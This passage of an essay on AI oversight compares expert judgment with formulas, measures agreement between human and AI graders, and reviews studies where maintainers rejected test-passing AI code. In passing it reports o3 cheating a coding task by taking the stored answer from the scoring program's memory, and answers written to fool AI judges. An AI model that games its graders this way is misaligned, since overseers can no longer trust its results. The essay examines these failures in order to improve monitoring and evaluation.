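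The formula has an accuracy of G × Rₑ, or about 0.31. The psychologist gets only 77% of that because of inconsistency, a loss of 0.07, but gains back 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64, or nearly 0.05, from insight into the profiles that a sum doesn't capture. This leaves the psychologist about 0.03 less accurate than the formula. Later research that Kuncel and colleagues summarise usually finds that this extra insight is very small or absent.

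A gain of 0.03 is small. Goldberg got a better result, 0.35, by averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists, which also reduces inconsistency. Fitting a formula to the average did not improve on that, but averaging requires every psychologist to read every case. A company that wants people to review AI transcripts may gain more from a second and third reader than from a formula that imitates the first, if it can afford the extra readers.

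### Why the exact weights matter so little

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) doubted that capturing an expert's policy was why Goldberg's formulas worked. He and his colleague Bernard Corrigan built formulas with random weights, fixing only the sign of each weight so that a higher college grade, for instance, always counted in a student's favour. They also tried weighting every factor equally, after putting all the factors on a common scale. The table gives average correlations with the outcome.

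| What was to be predicted | Expert or other judge | Formula fitted to the judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by students there | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Oregon faculty's later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
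| Values assigned to ellipses in a laboratory | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as weights taken from the judges, and equal weights did better than both. This is because two sums of the same factors tend to rank people similarly as long as no factor changes sign. For example, if X and Y are unrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80. Someone who knows which factors matter, and in which direction, therefore knows most of what is needed to build a good formula.

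Some of the numbers are weaker evidence than others. Most of the judges in these studies were students rather than experienced experts. The 0.19 for Oregon's admissions committee rests on only 23 students, because the committee kept changing its rating scale. But Dawes also reports that only 5 of the 29 psychologists in Goldberg's study beat equal weights.

Dawes took this to show that people are good at choosing what to look at and turning it into a usable score, but bad at combining the scores. He cites a study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The doctors scored several features of each sample and then rated how severe the disease was overall. Their overall ratings did not predict how long patients lived, but a formula that combined their scores for the features did. The formula had an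 advantage because Einhorn could fit it to known survival times, but it still relied on the doctors' scores.

Denver divided the work in a similar way when its police wanted new handgun bullets in the 1970s. Politicians and ballistics experts had been arguing about particular bullets. Two researchers, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve and had the ballistics experts rate each bullet on those points. The policymakers could not agree on which point mattered most, so the researchers weighted the points equally. The city adopted the resulting bullet, which stopped people more effectively than the old one and was less likely to injure them seriously.

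Preparing the data for a formula also takes judgment, and it can change whether the expert or the formula wins. In a study of 43 bank loan officers who predicted which firms would go bankrupt, 77% of the officers beat the formulas fitted to their predictions. Goldberg thought some of the financial ratios had very lopsided distributions, so he rescaled them and fitted the formulas again. This time, 72% of the formulas beat the officers.

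### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known objection to formulas. Suppose a formula puts the chance that a man will go to the cinema tonight at 90%, but a psychologist knows that he has just broken his leg. The psychologist should obviously overrule the formula, which leaves out broken legs because they are too rare.

Meehl accepted this but thought that psychologists seldom have evidence as clear as a broken leg, which is easy to verify and almost certain to keep someone at home. A feeling that a patient is different meets neither condition. Dawes knew of a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor that stopped using Goldberg's rule because it made obvious errors. The staff may well have been right about the errors, but correcting them helps only if the corrections introduce fewer errors than they remove.

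Several studies have given experts a formula's answer and let them depart from it. Dawes, Faust and Meehl describe one in which psychologists diagnosing psychosis saw the result of Goldberg's rule and knew how accurate it was. They improved a little, but every one of them would have done better by always following the rule. In another study, a formula for detecting progressive brain damage was right in 83% of cases. Seeing its result raised accuracy from 58% to 75% among experienced clinicians and from 63% to 68% among less experienced ones, but both groups remained less accurate than the formula because they sometimes overruled it. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians see too many exceptions, and thought they might do better if they overruled formulas less often.

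In many American courts, an algorithm recommends whether to release a defendant before trial, and a judge can overrule it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a 2023 working paper, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. Most of that 90% chose which recommendations to overrule no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seem to have made more use of relevant facts the algorithm lacked and to have reacted less to striking events.

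So broken-leg cases do exist, and a minority of people are good at spotting them. An average over all judges hides that minority. A court could identify those judges only by recording what the algorithm recommended, what each judge did and what happened next. A company whose reviewers can overrule a monitor would need the same kind of records.

But the argument that exceptions are rare is weaker when someone is looking for misbehaviour. Most of these contests measure how often a method is right across all cases, which is more informative when both outcomes are common, as in Goldberg's study, where 47% of patients were psychotic. At a base rate like the 0.7% that METR found for o3, a formula that cleared every run would be right more than 99% of the time but catch no misbehaviour. o3 taking the stored answer from the scoring program's memory was a broken leg, a rare and decisive fact for which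 the scorer had no entry. Overseers want to find such cases, so they have more reason than a parole board to let an expert overrule a formula that has found nothing wrong, though they still need to count how many harmless runs the expert flags.

### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to settle when intuition is reliable. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgment, while Klein studied people such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions quickly. They agreed that the environment must be regular enough for someone to learn its patterns, and that the expert must have had long practice with feedback (summarised in Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, 2026).

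These conditions may help explain why doctors did better than psychologists in the contests. An emergency doctor who suspects a broken ankle soon sees the X-ray. A psychologist who reads a questionnaire may never find out whether the diagnosis was right, and so has little chance to improve. Experience alone is not enough, and an expert can feel confident without meeting either condition.

Goldfarb and colleagues suggest that medical diagnosis, intelligence analysis and legal reasoning may all meet the conditions. Most of them work at Forum AI, which builds AI judges from expert opinion, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Their case is stronger for medicine than for intelligence analysis, where the truth may come out years later or not at all. Feedback also varies among reviewers of AI work. A programmer who approves a change to a website soon finds out if the site breaks, but someone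 who reads transcripts for signs of deception rarely learns what they missed.

Psychiatrists and psychologists who assess the risk of violence have developed a compromise called structured professional judgment. The HCR-20, a widely used tool, lists 20 risk factors, including past violence, poor insight and a lack of support. The assessor rates every factor, then judges whether the overall risk is low, moderate or high, without having to add up the ratings. The assessor can let a single fact decide the matter, including one that a formula would miss. Because the assessor has recorded each rating, a colleague can check what went into the decision.

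The compromise seems to work about as well as a formula. A 2010 meta-analysis by Yang, Wong and Coid found that nine tools for predicting violence were about equally accurate, whether they used fixed formulas or were designed for structured judgment. However, researchers often test the HCR-20 by adding up its ratings, which is itself a formula. Such tests support the choice of factors but cannot show whether the assessor's final judgment is more accurate than the sum.

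### Applying the results to AI oversight

The contests require a known outcome. For a coding task, a developer can often find one by running the program on new inputs or waiting to see whether it fails in use. It is much harder to establish whether an agent meant to mislead its user, and an expert's opinion is often the only answer available.

Outcomes can also be missing for some cases. A judge who jails a defendant cannot learn whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Developers have the opposite problem if they investigate only the transcripts a monitor flags, because they learn nothing about the ones it clears. A fair contest between a monitor and an expert would also have to include a random sample of the cleared transcripts.

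A formula also needs facts that someone can code beforehand. Goldberg's psychologists worked from 11 numbers, whereas a transcript may contain thousands of actions. Edits to a test file or visits to a folder that holds the solution are easy to count, but it is harder to code whether a summary leaves out a failure that the user would want to know about. Dawes's results suggest having an expert or an AI judge score each of these points separately, then combining the scores with a fixed rule. The rubrics that Goldfarb and colleagues distil from interviews with experts are partly an attempt at this. AI judges score the points that need judgment, and ordinary code adds up the scores.

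Finally, the people being assessed in these contests mostly did not change their behaviour to suit the formula. Psychiatric patients sometimes try to look healthier than they are, which is why the questionnaire includes the L scale. But no patient took it thousands of times and saw the score after each attempt, as a model in training effectively does.

AI training already uses something close to Goldberg's imitation of an expert. When no program can check a model's answers, developers often have people rate them and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. Like Goldberg's formulas, the reward model learns from judgments rather than outcomes, and it can average out the carelessness and bad days of individual raters. But it is a large network without their short list of weights to inspect, so Goldberg's finding does not guarantee that it will grade better than the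 people it learned from.

Imitation also preserves the errors that raters share. Goldberg quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, who had warned that if judges have common misconceptions about how much a piece of information matters, a formula built from their decisions will also weight it wrongly. If most raters are more impressed by a confident answer than by a correct one, a reward model that imitates them well will favour confident answers more consistently than any of them did.

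## Studies of whether graders agree with one another

Researchers can check whether two graders give the same answer even when nobody knows the right one. Psychiatrists have done this since the 1950s, because no blood test or scan confirms most of their diagnoses. They found little agreement, rewrote their manual to increase it, and then argued about whether the new categories were real illnesses. Developers who rely on AI judges face much the same problems.

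### Agreement on psychiatric diagnoses

The first two editions of the DSM, the American manual of mental disorders, described each disorder in a short paragraph, and clinicians judged how closely a patient matched it. According to *Classification of Alcohol Use Disorders*, clinicians found this easy to use, but studies in the 1960s found that the lack of explicit criteria made diagnoses less reliable. *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* describes a joint project which found that American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than British psychiatrists, who were more likely to diagnose mood disorders. A study of agreement within either country alone could not have revealed this difference.

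Two clinicians who guess will sometimes agree. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa, a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In 1974 the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer and the statistician Joseph Fleiss used kappa to reanalyse earlier studies of diagnosis. They judged agreement satisfactory for only three broad categories (including alcoholism), no better than fair for schizophrenia, and poor for most other conditions.

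Spitzer later led the work on DSM-III (1980), which replaced the paragraphs with checklists. To be diagnosed with a major depressive episode, a patient needed low mood or a loss of interest, plus at least four of eight listed symptoms. The clinician still judged whether each symptom was present, but no longer decided how to combine those judgments.

Checklists did not make clinicians agree on every diagnosis. In field trials before DSM-5 came out in 2013, pairs of clinicians separately interviewed the same patients. Kappa was 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder, which includes dementia, 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder and 0.40 for alcohol use disorder. *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* reports that it was only 0.28 for major depression, one of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry. Florian Seemüller, a psychiatrist in Munich, called this "very disappointing"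 in *DSM-5*, a collection of psychiatrists' views. The criteria may not be the only cause of the disagreement, because the trials used ordinary clinicians in their usual settings and patients may describe themselves differently on different days.

Other critics cared more about validity. *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms* explains that the psychiatrists who wrote DSM-III knew their categories needed validating but had too little information to do it. They put reliability first and hoped that validity would follow. Psychiatrists had already suggested tests for a category, such as whether the disorder runs in families, follows a typical course or responds to a particular treatment. Clinicians using a checklist can agree on a category that passes none of these tests. Under the 1980 rule, two patients could both be diagnosed with major depression without sharing any of the eight symptoms, so two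 clinicians could agree perfectly on a label that covered several different illnesses.

### Kappa when misbehaviour is rare

The formula for kappa is:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of cases on which the two graders agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each flagged as many cases as before but picked them at random.

Suppose two people each read the same 1,000 transcripts. Each flags 20 for misbehaviour, including 10 that both flag. They disagree about 20 transcripts and agree about the other 980, so Pₒ is 98%. By chance, both would flag a transcript 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of the time and both would clear it 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.04% of the time, so Pₑ is 96.08%. Kappa is therefore (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49.

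The 98% agreement reveals little because it comes almost entirely from transcripts that neither reader flagged. Each reader confirmed only half of the other's flags, and when bad cases are rare, kappa is close to that proportion.

| First reader's flags in 1,000 | Second reader's flags | Flags in common | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 490 | 98% | 0.96 |
| 20 | 20 | 10 | 98% | 0.49 |
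| 20 | 0 | 0 | 98% | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 96% | −0.02 |

In the third row, the second reader could have cleared every transcript without reading any of them. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found a pattern like the one in the last row in real data. On one category of misuse, some AI judges' verdicts mostly matched, but their agreement beyond chance was near zero or even negative.

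Kappa can also make graders look worse than they are. When cases hardly differ, small disagreements lower the score a lot. In *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026), four experienced assessors rated a handful of counselling sessions and came within one point of each other 94% of the time. Yet their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that allows for more than two graders and ordered scales, was only 0.24, because the sessions had received similar scores. If a developer publishes the underlying counts (how many cases both readers flagged, only one flagged, and neither flagged), others can see which problem applies.

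### Why some questions produce more agreement

In *GDPval*, a benchmark covering 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI measured how far experts agree about professional work. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience in their occupation read a request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Two experts counted as agreeing fully if they made the same choice, half if one called a tie and the other picked a winner, and not at all if they picked opposite winners. On this measure, agreement averaged 70.8%.

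Patwardhan and colleagues did not report kappa, partly because their scores are ordered, although versions of kappa and alpha exist for ordered scores. We can roughly correct for chance. If experts prefer the AI's work about half the time, they would agree by chance about 50% of the time, and 70.8% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.42. Chance agreement would be higher for weaker models, whose work usually lost.

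*MKA* (2026) applied the same measure to a much narrower question, whether a piece of professional work met a single pass-or-fail criterion. People agreed 99.8% of the time. The two studies used different tasks and graders, but the narrower question probably explains much of the difference in agreement. Someone can check whether a spreadsheet includes a required total without judging whether the spreadsheet is good.

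AI judges also agree more about concrete questions. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 graded 26 answers on four criteria. They agreed most on the criterion with the most concrete definition, and their agreement was close to zero on the most general one. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) used raters that included language models to classify research papers. The raters mostly agreed on which statistic a paper had used (alpha 0.83), but much less on whether the paper had used it properly (alpha 0.54). The study's main conclusion depended on the second question.

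Breaking a judgment into narrow criteria raises agreement, but somebody has to choose the criteria. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), several people independently wrote rubrics for the same business cases. On average, a rubric had 10.7 items, and two rubrics for the same case differed by 3.6 items. People using different rubrics gave one case scores ranging from 0% to 100%. If they had all used the same rubric, the results would not have shown this disagreement, but they would still have disagreed about what a good answer contains.

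### AI judges compared with people

Researchers often ask whether an AI judge agrees with people as much as people agree with each other. In *GDPval*, a grader built on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, about five percentage points below the experts' agreement with each other. The same rough correction for chance gives a kappa of about 0.31 for the grader and 0.42 for the experts, so the grader's agreement beyond chance was about a quarter lower. The grader agreed with the experts less on work by OpenAI's more capable models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own answers. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts.

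*Judge's Verdict* (2025) reports an average kappa of 0.80 for people and counts an AI judge as human-like if its kappa is within one standard deviation of that. The judges that qualified scored between 0.78 and 0.82, but a narrow range is expected because they were selected for being close to the human average.

In *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026), an AI judge agreed with the consensus of human raters more closely than the raters agreed with one another. The judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, graded answers by Gemini models for sycophancy, the habit of pleasing users at the expense of the truth. Five people rated 73 of the answers. The judge's kappa with their consensus was 0.78, while the average kappa between two raters was 0.58. That average leaves out one pair, for which kappa was undefined because one rater gave the same label to every answer they both rated. Counting that pair as zero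 lowers the average to 0.52.

| Source | People with one another | AI judge with people |
|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues, percentage agreement | 70.8% | 65.7% |
| *MKA*, percentage agreement | 99.8% | 96.2% |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, scores within ten points | 46.7% | 40% |
| Keough, kappa | 0.52 to 0.58 | 0.78 |

Keough's comparison favors the judge. A consensus of several people averages out individual slips, as averaging 29 psychologists did in Goldberg's study, so it is easier to agree with than any one person. A fair test would also compare each person with the consensus of the others. The raters were also not independent, since one was Keough and three were members of Keough's family. Their consensus labeled only 9 of the 73 answers sycophantic. The judge caught 6 of those 9 (67%), although it agreed with the consensus on 96% of all answers.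 With so few sycophantic answers, the true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from 0.42 to 1.

Agreement on the verdict also hid disagreement about how sycophantic an answer was. The five people's severity scores agreed poorly, with an average kappa of 0.21, and the judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.23 with theirs. The people tended to treat refusing a request and not flattering the user as the same thing, while the judge treated them as almost unrelated. Three other AI judges also separated the two when they graded a larger sample. So the AI judges shared an interpretation of the rubric that the people did not, and the audit can't show which interpretation was better.

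### Giving a judge the experts' standards

Goldfarb and colleagues at Forum AI tried to raise agreement by writing down how experts think. They interviewed senior experts about AI answers on political news, turned recurring patterns of reasoning into editorial standards, and revised any wording that experts kept interpreting differently. Experts who had not helped write the standards then applied them to new answers. When two of these experts disagreed about an answer, a senior expert chose the final label. The company built AI judges to reproduce the final labels.

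| What they graded | Alpha between two experts | AI judge's F1 against the final labels |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source an answer cites | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a source is state-controlled | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Whether an answer is neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Which way a non-neutral answer leans | 0.65 | 0.79 |

F1 combines the share of a judge's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Unlike alpha, it does not subtract chance agreement, so we can't compare the two columns directly. Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that their judges match experts about as well as experts match each other, but this table doesn't show that.

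They also compared the guided judge with two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, which had to write their own rubrics for source quality. The guided judge agreed with the experts on which sources were bad with a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.03 for Claude Code's rubric and 0.30 for Codex's. Its scores for overall sourcing quality, on a 100-point scale, were off by about 13 points on average, while the other two were off by 28 or 29.

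This is good evidence that written standards can convey what a particular group of experts means by a bad source, but weaker evidence that the unguided agents had poor judgment. The experts counted commercial content, informal content and state-controlled outlets as bad sources. The guided judge had those categories, while the agents had only a short task description, some examples and one chance to revise. A person who had never seen the standards might also have done badly. Forum AI also has a commercial interest in showing a large gap between the guided judge and the agents. It would be useful for someone else to repeat the comparison with a second group of experts and standards written by that group.

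In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (2026), Dev, Paskov and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, tested whether more elaborate instructions help models grade. They used four sets of material that experts had already graded: school essays, answers to biology questions, records of agents trying to order DNA, and responses to harmful requests. The simplest method put the experts' rubric into a single prompt. The others had a model rewrite the rubric, graded listed items one at a time, split the rubric into weighted sub-criteria, or tuned the prompt automatically.

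The simple method usually came closest to the experts. With GPT-4.1, its average error was 13% of the scale on the essays, 12% on biology, 4% on the DNA task and 10% on harmful requests. Splitting the rubric into sub-criteria raised the error on harmful requests to 24%. This is some evidence against applying Dawes's advice to AI judges by having them score separate points and combining the scores with a rule. But a model had chosen the sub-criteria, and the researchers had set the weights using artificial examples, whereas Dawes relied on experts to choose what to look at. Grading listed items separately did seem to help some smaller models on the biology questions.

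Dev and colleagues also had three non-experts grade some of the essays and another three grade the biology answers. Their errors, at 16% and 19%, were somewhat larger than GPT-4.1's. After the researchers allowed for differences between individual graders, the gap was clear for the essays but not for biology. The judge cost less than a thousandth as much. These were older models, so current judges may do better. The researchers treated the experts' scores as the truth and did not report how far the experts disagreed, so we can't tell how much of the remaining error is the judge's.

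### Whether a judge agrees with itself

Epstein's replay of 378 game actions also measured how often an AI referee reverses its own rulings. In each of the nine games, scripted players proposed actions, claimed a chance of success and listed points for and against. The referee used these to set a target number and sometimes a bonus, and a 20-sided die decided whether the action succeeded. The replay kept the same die rolls, so an outcome could change only if the ruling did.

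For example, a player claims a 60% chance. The rulebook converts that into a target of 9 and adds 2 to the roll, so a roll of 10 becomes 12 and the action succeeds. Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely on the same action, set the target at 12 and added nothing, so the same roll failed.

Six weeks after the first runs, Epstein had each judge rule on the same actions again. The table shows the share of outcomes that changed.

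| Judge | When adjusting the rulebook's number | When ruling freely |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

In all nine games, both judges were at least as steady when adjusting the rulebook's number as when ruling freely. A starting number can be expected to reduce variation. But Opus was steadier than Gemini when adjusting the number, even though it departed from it far more often, so its consistency did not come simply from copying the rulebook. Replacing one judge with the other changed about 3 percentage points more outcomes than the judges' own inconsistency would explain, but nine games are too few to be confident of that difference.

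Most of the changes did not show in the totals. Under the rulebook, 271 actions succeeded. A panel of four AI judges allowed 279, but it reversed 40 individual outcomes, mostly in ways that cancelled out. This may not matter to a developer who only wants an average score, but it matters much more to someone who wants to know whether a particular agent cheated. It also matters when a conclusion depends on few rulings. One of the exercise's published findings rested on 15 rulings, and its frequency changed on every judge's second run. Another rested on 190 rulings and changed in only one game, on one of the repeat runs.

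Epstein did not measure which rulings were right. The games had no correct answers, and no human umpires ruled on the same actions. The rulebook is perfectly consistent, but it bases the target on the odds the player claims, so a player who exaggerated would get an easier target every time. The repeat runs also covered only one exercise and two judges. Epstein founded a consultancy that designs war games and could profit if evaluators adopted these methods.

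### How agreement can hide a shared mistake

If two readers have the same blind spot, they will agree about every case in it. In the earlier example, each reader flagged 20 transcripts, and 10 of these were flagged by both. Suppose all the flags were correct. The second reader found half of the first reader's cases, so we might guess that the second reader finds half of all cases. The total would then be 40, of which the two readers together found 30. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching animals on two occasions and counting how many were caught both times.

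The estimate works only if the readers miss cases independently. If neither recognises a certain kind of deception, those cases appear on neither list, however many there are. If the readers had 19 flags in common, the same calculation would put the number of missed cases near zero, even with all of those cases missing.

AI judges are especially likely to share mistakes because developers train them on much of the same text. Epstein describes a question about Australian clinical policy that eight AI systems got wrong. An AI auditor then checked the answer key and agreed with the eight systems rather than the official source. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four AI judges graded answers to medical questions where the right response was often to admit uncertainty. On the 50 answers that two clinicians also graded, all four judges were more lenient than the stricter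 clinician. Adding a fifth judge with the same tendency would not have made the panel's verdict safer.

A grader can reach perfect agreement by ignoring the work. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) points out that a judge which always gives the same verdict is completely consistent. It recommends testing whether the verdict stays the same after an edit that makes no difference to what is being graded, and whether it changes after a small edit that does.

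Dev and colleagues at RAND may have accidentally produced something like the constant judge. When they tuned their prompts automatically for the DNA task, four models had exactly the same average error, 18.8%, and the same spread of errors. Most likely, all four were giving nearly identical grades. With the plain rubric, the same models differed from one another and had errors of only 4% to 6%.

Agreement is also a poor measure of whether an answer can fool the judge. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) had a model write answers that would score well on a criterion while violating its purpose. Rewriting the criteria reduced the share of attempts that fooled the judge from 46.4% to 36.0%. Alpha between judges fell slightly, from 0.531 to 0.519, so a developer who tracked only agreement would have thought the new rubric slightly worse.

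Trying to raise agreement can cause graders to miss problems. The usual method is to make disputed criteria more concrete, as Goldfarb and colleagues did. This is often right, because many disputes come from vague wording. But an open question such as "did anything else look wrong?" will always produce disagreement, since one reader notices things that another does not, so someone who wants a high kappa has a reason to remove it. Suppose the only remaining questions are whether the agent edited the tests and whether it opened the folder with the solution. Two readers of o3's kernel would agree perfectly, answering no to both, and would miss that it cheated by taking the answer from the scoring program's memory.

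Epstein has proposed an experiment to test this argument. AI judges would grade with increasingly specific rubrics, after researchers add legitimate conduct that the rubrics do not mention, such as an honest refusal or a safety warning. If the argument is right, the judges should agree more as the rubrics become more specific, but notice less of the unlisted conduct. Nobody has reported running the experiment yet.

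### Reasons to keep disagreement on record

Most studies reduce disagreement to a single label before they test a judge. At Forum AI, a senior expert settles ordinary disputes, and a larger group votes on those where reasonable experts differ deeply. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that this discards ambiguity that may be meaningful, and they plan to mark ambiguous cases in future. A judge trained only on final labels cannot learn which cases experts found obvious and which they argued over at length.

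The loss is greater when the aim is to catch misbehaviour. In the earlier example, a company would investigate 10 transcripts if it required both readers to flag them, and 30 if one flag were enough. The extra 20 may be false alarms, or one reader may have seen something that the other missed, and neither kappa nor a majority vote can show which. Keough withdrew an earlier kappa of 0.71 that seems to have come from three raters chosen after a fourth, who "agreed with no one", was excluded. The fourth rater may have been careless, but excluding people for disagreeing raises kappa whether they were wrong or right.

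Averaging ratings keeps some of the information that a single label loses. In one part of the German counselling study, four experts rated the same 24 sessions. One expert's rating had a reliability of 0.53, and the average of all four had a reliability of 0.82, on a scale where 1 means that the ratings reflect only differences between sessions. But an average can hide a serious problem that only one expert noticed, and it can be hard to interpret. For the harmful requests, Dev and colleagues added up three people's yes-or-no verdicts and treated middling totals as partly harmful responses. A total of 1 might equally mean that the response was clearly harmful and two people missed it. A written reason from each grader would help to distinguish these cases.

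A single answer is useful in practice because reinforcement learning needs one score for each attempt and a company has to decide whether to release a model. Disagreement among AI judges may also be less informative than one would hope. In Epstein's four-judge panel, the spread of the members' estimates had almost no correlation (0.02) with whether the panel departed from the rulebook's outcome, although Epstein had expected the panel to be least reliable where the estimates were furthest apart. The members could also answer "not sure", but none of them did in 1,511 rulings.

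## Expert review of AI work that has passed automatic tests

Agreement between graders cannot expose a blind spot they share. Researchers who want to know what a fixed check misses can therefore show work that passed it to the people who would have to use or maintain that work. Software suits this design because large open-source projects already have maintainers who read each proposed change, decide whether to accept it, and have to deal with the consequences if it turns out badly.

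METR's *Research Update* describes a small pilot from August 2025, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects. The model passed the human developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR staff then read 15 attempts and found that none was ready to use. They looked for five kinds of fault: incorrect core functionality, too few tests, poor documentation, formatting errors, and other weaknesses in the code.

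Only four of those 15 had passed the developers' tests, so the pilot provides little evidence about what the tests missed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting errors, and one got the core functionality wrong. The staff estimated that repairing such a change would take 26 minutes on average, while the projects' own developers had taken 1.3 hours to do the tasks themselves. But the staff were not maintainers, and they knew an AI had written the code.

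### METR's study with maintainers

In March 2026, METR published a larger study with real maintainers. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 reported problems in open-source Python projects. An agent sees the report and the code as it stood at the time, and its change counts as a solution if it passes tests the agent cannot see. Four maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models and said whether they would accept each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. METR did not tell them who had written each change, although they could sometimes have guessed from the style or remembered an old change.

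Some of the conditions favoured the AI agents. METR removed leftover debugging files and told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, the only fault that all four passing changes in the pilot shared. But each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise a change after a maintainer comments on it. METR therefore does not claim that the agents could not write acceptable code.

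After adjusting for the maintainers' own inconsistency, METR found that the share of attempts they accepted was 24.2 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests. It concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass. The length of task that a model could complete half the time also depended heavily on the grader. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was about 50 minutes of human work when the tests were the grader and about 8 minutes when the maintainers were. Both estimates are rough because the benchmark's tasks do not vary much in length.

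Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. The mildest was poor code quality, meaning the change was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. A more serious reason was that the change broke something else in the project. The most serious was that it did not properly fix the reported problem, although it had passed tests written to check for a fix.

The reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes that passed the tests without solving the problem. Maintainers accepted hardly any more changes from Claude Opus 4, but many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now fell short only on quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than Anthropic's models.

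### Allowing for noisy experts

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human changes, even though the projects had accepted all of them before. On average, they rated these changes as 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejections were probably about finishing touches on which maintainers differ. Maintainers would presumably have reacted the same way to an AI-written change of the same quality. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if maintainers accept 34% of a model's attempts, its adjusted score is 50%.

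The table shows how this affects the average result. METR published the gaps for AI attempts before and after the adjustment, and the approximate percentages are calculated from those gaps.

| | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human changes | 100% | 68% | 32 points |
| AI attempts, before adjustment | about 58% | about 23% | 34.9 points |
| AI attempts, after adjustment | about 58% | about 33% | 24.2 points |

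The adjustment is uncertain. With only 47 human changes, the result is consistent with a true acceptance rate from about 55% to 81%, so the gap could be from about 16 to 30 points. If maintainers accepted some of the old changes because they recognised them, 68% is too high and the real gap is smaller. Dividing by 0.68 also corrects only for good work that maintainers reject, so any bad work they accept makes the gap look smaller than it is.

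METR also tried a looser standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human changes met this standard, and the results for the AI models were very similar to the main ones.

The gap appeared in all three projects but ranged from 18 points at scikit-learn to 43 at pytest. Only one pytest maintainer took part in the study, so the larger gap there may be due to the project's higher standards or to that person being stricter. The two scikit-learn maintainers divided the changes between them, so we can't tell how often two maintainers of the same project would disagree.

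If expert reviewers accept only 68% of acceptable work, a rejection alone is weak evidence that something is seriously wrong. The reviewer's reason for rejecting the work is more informative.

The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, and developers have released several generations since, so the size of the gap for current models is unknown. In METR's data, the maintainers' acceptance rate rose about 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, which would suggest the gap was growing. But when the analysis includes only models that were the best available at release, the difference is much smaller and could easily be chance.

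### Good work that tests reject

Fixed checks also sometimes reject valid work. METR had maintainers review 31 changes, from 27 tasks, that had failed the tests. The tests had rejected a valid change in only one task. The sample was not random, and with so few tasks the true share of such tasks could be as high as 19%.

A larger audit found many more faulty tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 tries, all from the same benchmark. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, although three experts had checked every one before the benchmark came out in 2024.

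In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that were not in the description. One task was to make a diagram tool read the type labels in Python code. The tests loaded a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the description, so a working solution that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not include. For example, one description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a human change that fixed three faults.

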